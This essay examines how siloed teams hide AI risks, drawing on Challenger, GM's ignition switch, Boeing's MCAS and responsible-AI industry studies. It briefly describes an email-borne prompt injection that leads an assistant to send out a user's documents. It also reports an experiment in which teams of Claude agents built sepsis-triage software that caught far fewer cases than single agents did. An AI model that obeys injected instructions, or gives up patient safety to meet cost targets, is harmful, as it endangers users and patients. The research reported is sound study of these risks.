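# Siloed AI teams and the missing view of a company's whole AI activity

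## What a silo is and who loses sight of what

Large companies build artificial intelligence (AI) in many separate teams. One team trains a model, another builds a chatbot with it, a third buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and each may know little about what the others are doing. An organisational silo is a team or unit whose work is largely unknown to the rest of its organisation. Most silos do no harm, but a silo becomes a safety problem when the people who check AI systems or are accountable for them cannot see which systems exist or how those systems affect one another.

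### Secrecy and drift

Some silos are deliberate. Compartmentalisation divides a project's information so that each person sees only a part. Managers usually enforce it with a need-to-know rule, which gives staff only the information their own task requires. Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work* describes an extreme case at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, which grew from about 200 to almost 10,000 employees between 1939 and 1945. Its rules forbade staff to discuss their work with anyone but their immediate colleagues. Most did not know what they were really working on, and some did not know that they belonged to a codebreaking organisation. AI has deliberate silos too, such as Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google's managers kept secret from most of the company.

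Other silos form by drift, as a company grows and divides its labour, without anyone hiding anything. Costas and Grey reserve "secrecy" for intentional concealment, so a team that never thinks to mention its work is not being secretive. *Silo mentality in teams* names rapid growth and restructuring as likely contributors. Firms also group their experts together because this simplifies complicated work, but *Organizational silofication* points out that each group then judges everything from its own bounded perspective. The organisation chart may not be the main cause. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, cite research in which the nature of people's tasks determined who talked to whom more than structural isolation did. If that is right, a company could reorganise its departments and still have the same silos.

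The difference affects which remedy will work. A team that is hidden by accident will probably cooperate with an AI inventory, a maintained list of all the AI systems an organisation builds or uses, with the owner, purpose and risk of each, but a team under orders to keep quiet will leave its project off the list. In practice the two causes mix, because organisations with ingrained habits of secrecy conceal more than they have a practical reason to, as Costas and Grey observe.

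Drift can also hide a danger whose basic facts everyone knows. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) looks back on her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in its booster rockets, the O-rings, had failed. A presidential commission put much of the blame on managers who had suppressed information. Vaughan went through NASA's records and concluded that the trouble was "structural secrecy, not individual secrecy". Everyone concerned had known for years that flights were damaging the O-rings, but the organisation's layers and routines unintentionally obscured how serious the damage was. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told her that she made the people involved "sound like puppets". He had a point, because the concept is better at explaining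 why nobody stepped in for years than at settling who should have. But the pattern outlasted the accident. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the findings of the investigating board, on which Vaughan sat, echoed those on Challenger.

### Who lacks the view, and how much of it

Four groups inside a company can lack a view of its whole AI activity: the product staff who build and run its systems, the safety reviewers, the top managers, and the directors, who sit on the board and oversee management. (A safety review here is any check of a system for harm, privacy, security or misuse that is meant to happen before release or use.) These groups usually have part of the view. A person's level of view is how much of a project they can see, and there are four levels. With the tool that ranks job applicants,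 some people may know only that the project exists, while others may know that its purpose is to rank applicants. A few will know what its risk tests found, for instance that it marks down older candidates. Fewer still will have the full technical detail, meaning the code, the training data and the model itself.

People who have the technical detail don't necessarily have what is known at the other levels. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls the young technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the wartime Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. They handled numbers all day, but nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Then the laboratory's director got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose. The group had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and it solved nine in the next three months.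 Feynman credits the explanation, and he describes technicians who began to invent better methods and work nights unprompted. But he had also just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, so the explanation can't account for all of the improvement.

Product staff in a large AI company are often in a similar position. They know their own component well but may not know that a neighbouring project exists. Reviewers see what teams send them. Top managers generally know that the big projects exist and what they are for, but they get the risk findings in summary, and a summary can leave out the finding that mattered. NASA, for example, reviewed each launch in four tiers. Vaughan found that engineers at the bottom tier argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had been dropped. Directors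 are even further removed, since most of what they learn about a project comes through the managers they oversee.

### How a safety review fails

A safety review normally starts when a team submits a form or document describing its system, its data and its intended users. The reviewers ask questions, perhaps require tests or changes, and then approve the project or send it back. Their review depends on what the team chose to write. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in firms with AI embedded in their core business, and 11 complained of too much reliance on good faith and assumptions. The sample was small, came from the researchers' own networks and covered only Ireland and the UK, but it included people in cyber security, data analytics and trust and safety, who are well placed to notice this problem.

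A silo can defeat this procedure in four ways.

The simplest way for a project to escape review is for the team never to file it. Its managers may want the project kept quiet, or the team may believe that an internal tool or a small update doesn't count. Either way, the reviewers have nothing to review. NASA's outside safety regulators had this problem. They were independent, but they inspected infrequently, and Vaughan reports that they heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers had already defined it as serious.

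A team may also submit an incomplete filing. It may leave out a feature that it thinks is irrelevant or has been ordered not to disclose, or it may use another team's component without knowing what is inside. An incomplete filing is harder for reviewers to notice than a missing one because it looks complete.

Two changes can also each pass review and do harm together. The clearest example comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. Army policy kept Oak Ridge from learning what Los Alamos knew about the bomb. Feynman recalls that the senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that those below them did not know what they were doing at all. The Army had estimated how much purified uranium a bomb would take and judged the plant safe because it would never hold that much.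 It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so that a tenth or even a hundredth of that amount can start a lethal reaction in solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger on a visit, when he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and learned that they meant to handle the purified material the same way. Feynman visited after him and found that the danger was greater, because Segrè had noticed a large lot of boxes in one room but missed another lot stacked on the other side of the same wall.

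An inspector who checked each room separately could have passed both. Feynman tells the story for laughs and makes himself its hero, but the physics is sound, and the same kind of error is easy to recognise in software. Suppose one team lets an AI assistant read incoming email and another lets it send files. Each change may be reasonable alone, but with both in place, a stranger can email the assistant instructions to send out the user's documents. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argued early on, in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, that many of AI's harms come from several systems acting together on people's lives, while engineers tend to look for the harm in a single product.

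Lastly, a company-wide rule may have no owner. For example, if every team must delete customers' data after 30 days, no single team answers for whether the company as a whole does so. Schiff and colleagues call this by an older name, the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread so widely that it becomes muddled. Engineers expect managers or liability officers to take care of the wider effects, and the ethicists the company brings in may have no real say. Some of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed likewise said that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and felt that another department should handle it, while compliance teams were often cut off from the operations they were meant to check. Ten of the 15 interviewees named siloed departments as a problem. Three mentioned a partial remedy, a steering committee or AI council with members from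 several departments.

These failures take very different amounts of information to catch. A reviewer can catch an unfiled project just by learning that it exists. Catching a missing part takes technical detail, at least for a sample of projects, because someone has to compare the filing with the system itself. Catching an unowned rule takes little detail about any one team, but someone has to look across all of them. The dangerous pair is hardest to catch under a need-to-know rule, because someone must understand both projects and neither team needs to know about the other to do its own work.

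Even a correct warning may not be enough if the people who receive it don't understand the reason for it. At Oak Ridge, a colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not obey safety rules they did not understand. The colonel agreed to let him explain, and the plant's engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

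### Thirty teams, as an illustration

Suppose a company has 30 AI teams that work independently. Any two of them might make changes that interact, which gives 30 × 29 ÷ 2, or 435, possible pairs. Reviewing each team alone takes 30 reviews and tests none of the pairs. Most pairs won't interact, but if even one in a hundred does in a way that matters, that is about four pairs, and reviewers who look at one team at a time can't tell which ones. The problem grows quickly, since doubling the number of teams to 60 raises the number of pairs to 1,770, roughly four times as many.

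Now suppose that each team has a 2% chance of breaking a shared rule in a given year, such as the one about deleting data. Each has a 98% chance of keeping it. The chance that all 30 keep it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, about 55%, so the chance that at least one team breaks it is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

Each team's manager can truthfully report a risk of one in fifty, while the company as a whole faces a risk of about one in two.

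This result depends heavily on the assumption that the teams are independent, and real teams copy one another's code and habits. At the extreme, all 30 might use the same deletion tool, which has a 2% chance of a fault. The chance of any breach would then be only 2%, but a breach would affect all 30 teams at once. A reviewer would want to know which of these situations the company is in, and that also requires looking at the teams together.

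### Why firms divide the work anyway

A company still need not tell everyone everything. A small team that had to consult 29 others before each change would finish very little, and people who follow every project in a large firm have little attention left for their own. According to IPWatchdog's *Who Needs to Know?* (2021), the idea that most workers need to know little comes from the assembly line, where the man who mounted the wheel did not have to understand the rest of the car. Groups that keep to themselves can also be inventive. Bento, Tagliabue and Lorenzo reviewed 40 studies in *Organizational Silos* (2020) and concluded that silos threaten cooperation inside organisations, but they also describe research in which tight clusters of colleagues reinforce one another's new ideas and help them take hold.

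The security argument is simpler. The fewer people who know the details, the lower the risk that a competitor gets them, according to IPWatchdog. Computer scientists apply the same idea to user accounts. Under the "principle of least privilege", an account gets only the access its work requires, which makes failures less likely. AI companies such as OpenAI have adopted need-to-know rules for much the same reasons.

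It is difficult to measure how well compartmentalisation protects secrets. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), from the Federation of American Scientists, takes its figure from the Manhattan Project's declassified official history, which counts more than 1,500 leak investigations in one of the American government's most tightly guarded programmes. The figure shows that a compartmentalised project can still leak, but not how many more leaks a less guarded one would have had. Los Alamos offers a hint because it was an exception. According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings there because hard problems required an exchange of ideas, while workers elsewhere learned only what their own jobs required. Los Alamos was also where the physicist Klaus Fuchs worked, and he passed the bomb's secrets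 to the Soviet Union. One spy doesn't settle the matter, and Fuchs would have needed much of what he knew for his own work, but anyone who cites Los Alamos in favour of openness has to take him into account.

Borpujari (2021), in a historical study of the Manhattan Project, describes a group between insiders and outsiders whom the project told part of its secret, and treats this "open secrecy" as one way the project managed the conflict between the benefits of including people and the security of excluding them. In an AI company, a reviewer could know that a project exists and what its risk tests found without having access to the code or the model. This protects the technical secrets, but it helps less if the project's existence is itself the secret.

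## Divided knowledge at General Motors and Boeing

The most detailed evidence on divided knowledge inside companies comes from outside AI, because no inquiry into an AI failure has yet reconstructed who knew what, and when, in comparable depth. General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall small cars whose ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Boeing sold the 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software played a central part in two crashes.

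The investigators had unusual access. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, who told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Congressional staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). None of these inquiries was wholly disinterested. GM paid for its own, Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the FAA set up the panel that reviewed the FAA's work.

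### The ignition switch

An ignition switch needs enough torque, or resistance to turning, to hold the key in place. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars had far less than GM's specification required, so a driver could accidentally turn the key from Run to Accessory while driving. The engine would then stall, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. A single engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved the switch. Valukas found that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn the switch was below specification until 2013.

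As with the O-rings in Vaughan's account of structural secrecy, people at GM knew about the fault but not how serious it was. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the programme's quality manager had a stall while driving a test car. In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice that named the low torque as the cause and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. But GM's engineers did not consider a stall a safety issue, and those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory also disabled the airbags.

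Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a GM committee of engineers from across the vehicle's systems who were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected another. In March 2005 it received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees also favoured a committee with members from several departments. At GM this failed because the people investigating the stalls didn't have the one fact they needed, and the other members evidently didn't supply it. It was also unclear who could have ordered a fix. Valukas wrote that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), and he struggled to identify anyone who had made a decision.

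Then DeGiorgio fixed the switch without telling the investigators. According to Fortune (2014), he approved a stronger spring and plunger for the 2007 model on 26 April 2006, with no paperwork. He also kept the old part number, so anyone who looked up the switch would conclude that old and new cars had the same one.

This misled GM's own investigators for years. In 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with the company's liability lawyers, noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. He was right. But MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio denied the change when asked in 2009, and again later under oath. DeGiorgio has said he does not remember authorising it. A report that might have helped the investigators had been in GM's electronic files since 2007, but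 none of them recalled seeing it before 2014.

In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer settled the matter by taking apart switches from different cars and comparing them. GM's engineers could have done this as soon as Sprague became suspicious. GM then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. By June 2014 the recall covered 2.6 million cars. GM's own count, reported in The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, linked the switch to at least 13 deaths, and the number later rose.

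### How far silos explain GM's delay

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told employees that the report described a company that "operated in silos". In the same sentence, quoted in WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*, she also spoke of people who seemed to be looking for reasons not to act. These are different faults, and the evidence supports both. Divided knowledge explains the early years well, when the engineers handling the stalls did not know how the airbags worked, but it is a poor explanation for what came later. By 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be to blame, and the company's outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages, yet the investigation languished.

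Cost is the main rival explanation. GM's committees did argue over whether each possible fix was worth the money, but Valukas thinks they did so because they had failed to recognise a safety defect. The low price of the eventual fix partly supports him. Fortune reports that it cost GM nothing, while The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), an analysis of GM's engineering documents, puts it at 90 cents a car plus about $400,000 for tooling. Even at the higher figure, building all 2.6 million cars with the better switch would have cost about $2.7 million. It is hard to believe that managers who understood the danger would have refused to spend that, though recalling cars already on the road would have cost far more.

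The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejects this account. It wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out documents in which GM's top management treated stalling as a safety defect. If that is right, some top managers already knew enough, and ignorance explains much less of what happened. The group also pointed to death and injury reports from as early as 2004. Carmakers file such reports with the federal regulator, so the regulator would have had them too.

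DeGiorgio's conduct is a third possible explanation, and a strong one for the years after 2006. But his denials misled investigators for so long only because they relied on his word. They could have asked Delphi, the supplier that had worked with him on the change, or examined the switches.

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice-president and a senior product-liability lawyer, and Automotive World reports that it disciplined five more. It also set up a compensation fund and later issued a record number of recalls, which one senator called "a good sign" at a U.S. Senate hearing. The recalls suggest that GM had become more willing to act on defects it knew about, but they are weaker evidence that its engineers had become better at finding out what other engineers had changed.

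### Software that outgrew its safety analysis

In 2011, under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aeroplane. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which altered the handling when the nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responded to a sensor that measured the angle between the aeroplane and the oncoming air. The aeroplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

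In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots reported poor handling at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not update the safety analysis to match. Boeing's engineers had analysed Revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the aeroplane went into service with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new analysis.

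The higher limit let MCAS move the stabiliser further when a pilot reacted slowly. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. A single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees under the old limit, however slowly the pilot reacted. Under the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

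Boeing had reason to worry that pilots would react too slowly if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Engineers repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and Boeing has found no record that it gave any of them to the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had approved MCAS without knowing about the test pilot's slow reaction, the system's reliance on one sensor or its ability to activate repeatedly. He knew that the system existed and what it was for, but not what its risk tests had found.

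The FAA's knowledge was just as patchy. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign. A little over three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, "disconnected groups" elsewhere in the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS, and none was well placed to see its full implications.

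The rules also had a gap. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aeroplane, the FAA reviews the parts that change and the parts that the change affects. The sensor fell outside this review because Boeing had carried it over from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS used the sensor's data, and both accidents began with a false reading. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 more.

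### Pressure and oversight at Boeing

Knowledge at Boeing was divided partly because of commercial pressure, not simply through drift. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, speed trim. Boeing's lawyers reply that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing disclosed the system, and says it is difficult to know whether the company meant to deceive when it left MCAS out of the manuals and kept the test result to itself.

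Weak regulation made the problem worse. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing's procedures required the employees doing this work to try to resolve difficulties internally before taking them to the FAA, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on them. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

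Some of Boeing's failure had little to do with silos. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave faulty data, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. A week later employees at a meeting considered the problem and saw no need for a redesign, since Boeing's specialists expected pilots to cope. These people asked the right question but misjudged the answer. Siloing better explains why the leaders who could have overruled them never saw the full case for doing so.

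After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and agreed to describe it in the pilots' manuals. The FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the new version, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In autumn 2019 Boeing made Beth Pasztor, who had run its delegated certification work, head of product and services safety. Using the second sensor removes the weakness that both crashes exposed, but it doesn't show whether a Boeing team that changes a system now makes sure the people who assessed it find out.

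### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that an approval covers only the version the reviewers saw. AI teams often change a model, its instructions or the tools it can use, and the product can keep its name, much as GM's altered switch kept its part number. Each change therefore needs a new version number and a named person who decides whether the old review still holds. That decision also needs a check, because Boeing considered whether its analysis needed updating and reached the wrong answer.

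Reviewers also have to look at unchanged parts, because a new feature can make an old component dangerous, as MCAS did with the sensor. AI companies have had changes that passed separately but failed together. Reuse carries a similar risk. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as novel, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker, but that version used two sensors and acted only once per activation. An AI team that reuses a model another team has cleared may likewise lack the safeguards that made it acceptable.

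Other features of these cases don't apply as well to AI. GM's engineers could measure torque, and Boeing's could express the software's authority in degrees. An AI model's behaviour varies with what users ask of it, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from a single number that its power has quadrupled. AI models are also harder for outsiders to examine. The plaintiff's expert could take apart two switches, but a customer who uses a model on a company's servers can't inspect it, and the company may already have replaced the version that did the harm. This makes the company's own records even more important than they were at GM.

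Air crashes also lead to formal investigations, whereas an AI system's harms may be scattered among thousands of users who never learn of one another. AI companies have one advantage over GM, which had to recall millions of cars: they can often fix a fault on their own servers within hours. But this also makes it easy for a team to change a product long after its reviewers have moved on to other work.

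## What studies of AI teams have found

Investigators at GM and Boeing could compare people's accounts with their emails and test records, but researchers who study ordinary AI product teams usually have only the accounts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. ("Responsible AI" is the field's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns.) Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Researchers watched people at work in only three studies, using a method called contextual inquiry, and ran controlled experiments in only two.

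The review confirms that silos exist in AI companies but gives little information about how common they are. It cites three studies for the finding that spreading AI work across teams, even inside one organisation, creates friction that limits visibility and coordination. By contrast, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Judging by these counts, a lack of time and staff looks like a much bigger problem than a lack of information.

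But interviews are a poor way to find silos, because people can't mention a project they have never heard of. The GM engineers investigating the Cobalt could have told an interviewer if they were short of time, but not that the switch had been altered, because they didn't know.

The samples are also skewed. People who volunteer to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, or have more complaints. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. The review puts the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so its description of the samples needs some caution. All nine reviewers have published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, rather than systems that generate text or images. Deng and colleagues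 call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where fast work and high stakes may produce different problems.

### The accountability horizon

The review also borrows the term "accountability horizon" from *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). It means the point beyond which a participant in a chain of connected systems cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but often nothing further. In one of the paper's examples, a home thermostat uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. The thermostat's maker may not know who owns those thermometers or how well they work.

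This makes risks hard to assess, because an assessor needs to know both how an AI system was built and how people will use it. The company that trains a model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it, and the customers usually can't inspect the training or testing. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both, and that risk management is therefore arguably the wrong approach to governing these chains.

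That conclusion is too strong for a single company. Separate firms keep secrets and protect them with contracts, but a chief executive can order two departments to show a reviewer their work, so a horizon inside a company persists because managers want it or nobody has removed it.

The term also has less evidence behind it than the review implies. Deng and colleagues describe the horizon as documented in interviews, but Cobbe and colleagues interviewed nobody. They make a conceptual argument about separate companies, and applying it to teams within one firm is an analogy. Even for separate companies, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes empirical work on the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains as relatively underdeveloped.

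*Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user types. Several organisations in a chain can each add instructions, and each sees only its own, although the chatbot's behaviour depends on all of them. Two teams in one company could do the same, and a reviewer who read each team's instructions separately would miss a conflict between them.

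Cobbe and colleagues find that documents describing one model or one dataset are of limited help when the missing information is how things connect. The same applies to AI inventories. Even an inventory that described every system perfectly could miss a dangerous combination of two systems unless each entry also recorded which other systems it fed and which it drew on.

### Responsibility placed elsewhere

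Some developers don't want to see beyond their own part of the work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, all but one of them men. Most were engineers or researchers, and the group came from companies, universities and open-source projects. They found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and recommendations from earlier participants.

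Software engineers have divided large programs into modules since the 1970s so that people can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus argue that developers extend this habit from code to people. Their participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations did not think correcting biased output was his job. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed the final responsibility with the client. Another participant, who led a virtual-reality software team serving defence companies, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

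The division of work also weakened the reviews these companies did carry out, and could leave them incomplete. One participant had to fill in a privacy questionnaire that asked how the company secured its data storage, which only the IT department knew. At another company, software engineers often completed the ethics assessments. A researcher there who talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute, but said "it was not my role".

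Widder and Nafus discuss a client that wanted to track garment workers on video and called the project "object tracking". An engineer looked through the training footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report them as idle whenever they rested. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person to look at the footage. A reviewer who knew only the project's stated purpose would have had no reason to object, so in this case discovering its real purpose required technical detail. Because the engineer resisted quietly, her employer may have learned nothing from what she found.

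Some participants wanted to be better informed. One did not know whether the US Army used his team's software and wanted the company to tell him where his work ended up. Another learned from an executive announcement that the company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it. Better internal records would help people like these, but would do much less for the man who preferred to turn a blind eye, since he already knew roughly what he was avoiding.

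The developers were partly right, however, because someone who writes a general-purpose software library can't foresee every use of it. Widder and Nafus themselves criticise ethics checklists that assume such knowledge. They would rather developers build on what they do know and on their relationships with the people next to them in the supply chain.

Later work makes the same diagnosis. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity among four common barriers, and *No One to Blame* (2026) describes the "many hands" problem within companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that poor record-keeping makes it hard to trace where a failure began or who could repair it. But Ruster's work synthesizes earlier literature, so its agreement is not new evidence about how teams behave.

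### Coordinators and committees

Companies can try to close these gaps by giving someone the job of working across teams. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work in industry. The interviewees' most common complaints included a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives and managers who acted only under outside pressure. The researchers then discussed their early findings with attendees at a machine-learning conference. The resulting recommendations included better communication within and between levels of the organisation, and the power to veto a project at more than one level.

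*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), which Deng also led, looked more closely at how people from different professions work together. Through interviews and workshops with staff in a range of roles and companies, it found people doing what it calls "bridging" work to help teams get past the barriers between them, with little recognition from their organisations. Staff also "piggybacked" on existing company initiatives to get fairness work done at all.

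If two teams are linked only informally, through one programme manager who knows what both are doing, the company loses that knowledge when the manager leaves. The 2026 review gives some reason to worry about this, since it finds that user-facing, design and policy roles in responsible AI are scarce and often lack job security.

Later studies suggest that companies have become more organised. Before 2023, teams that tested their systems for unfair treatment of different groups often did so because of a public scandal or because one employee insisted. More recent participants describe regular testing procedures, specialist jobs and committees with members from several departments. Part of this change may reflect what people have learned to say in interviews, and most comparisons over time involve different people at different companies. A 2025 study by Vaast is more convincing because it draws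 on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the 2023 interviews, they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Rakova and colleagues' call for better communication seems to have had more effect than their call for a veto. Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards for algorithms remain relatively rare, and that existing boards often lack clear powers, resources or a place in the development process. GM's committees also lacked clear authority. Teams still document their work to different standards, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the documents.

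### Incident lessons that stayed put

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the problem of seeing all of a company's AI activity. From June 2024 to May 2025, Stanford University researchers worked with a multinational group of more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. The paper does not name the group, but five of its nine authors work at LVMH, the luxury-goods company.

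The group had a charter of AI principles that formally applied to every unit, but each unit had to work out how to comply, and the central office was still developing ways to check. The researchers interviewed staff and read internal documents about selected systems. They found that one unit might test a system for fairness while another measured only its performance. The group often had no single route for reporting a high-risk project. When a system caused trouble after launch, a unit might handle the incident itself without telling the rest of the group, and units shared lessons from past problems inconsistently or not at all.

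This matters even though the group is loosely structured, because the units had developed more than half of their AI systems jointly with the central organisation. For example, if ten shops use the same product-recommendation system and one discovers that it treats some customers badly, but adjusts its own copy without telling the others, the other nine keep the fault. The paper doesn't count such incidents, so it shows that the route for passing on lessons was missing, but not how much harm this did.

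Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend "visibility over control". The centre should know where each unit uses AI, how the unit evaluates it and who does the evaluating, but need not approve every decision. This would avoid the bottleneck of sending everything through one ethics board, but a reckless unit could carry on unless someone at the centre could intervene. The researchers partly address this problem by proposing common minimum standards and a way to escalate serious risks. They don't report testing whether the whole arrangement reduces harm.

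Their evidence has other limits. The company's own staff chose the systems to assess, prioritizing those that were high-risk or frequently used. The assessment left out AI tools bought from other firms, and the researchers had no direct access to code or system data. Midway through, they began asking for written answers before interviews, which let more people take part but made the study depend more on what staff chose to write, a difficulty safety reviewers also face. The researchers also noticed that people became defensive when the exercise felt like an audit of their mistakes, so a company that wants to hear about incidents has to consider how it asks, even if the law protects staff who report risks.

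### An experiment with teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks largely on their own. Researchers can rebuild a team of agents 30 times, changing one rule each time, to see which version is safer, which would be hard to do with a company. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The study used five versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and ran most arrangements about 30 times.

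In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives a minimum average cost of

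(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. Each team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which each built one part. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. For the two weakest models, the difference was five points or less. But capability did not predict the gap in general. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

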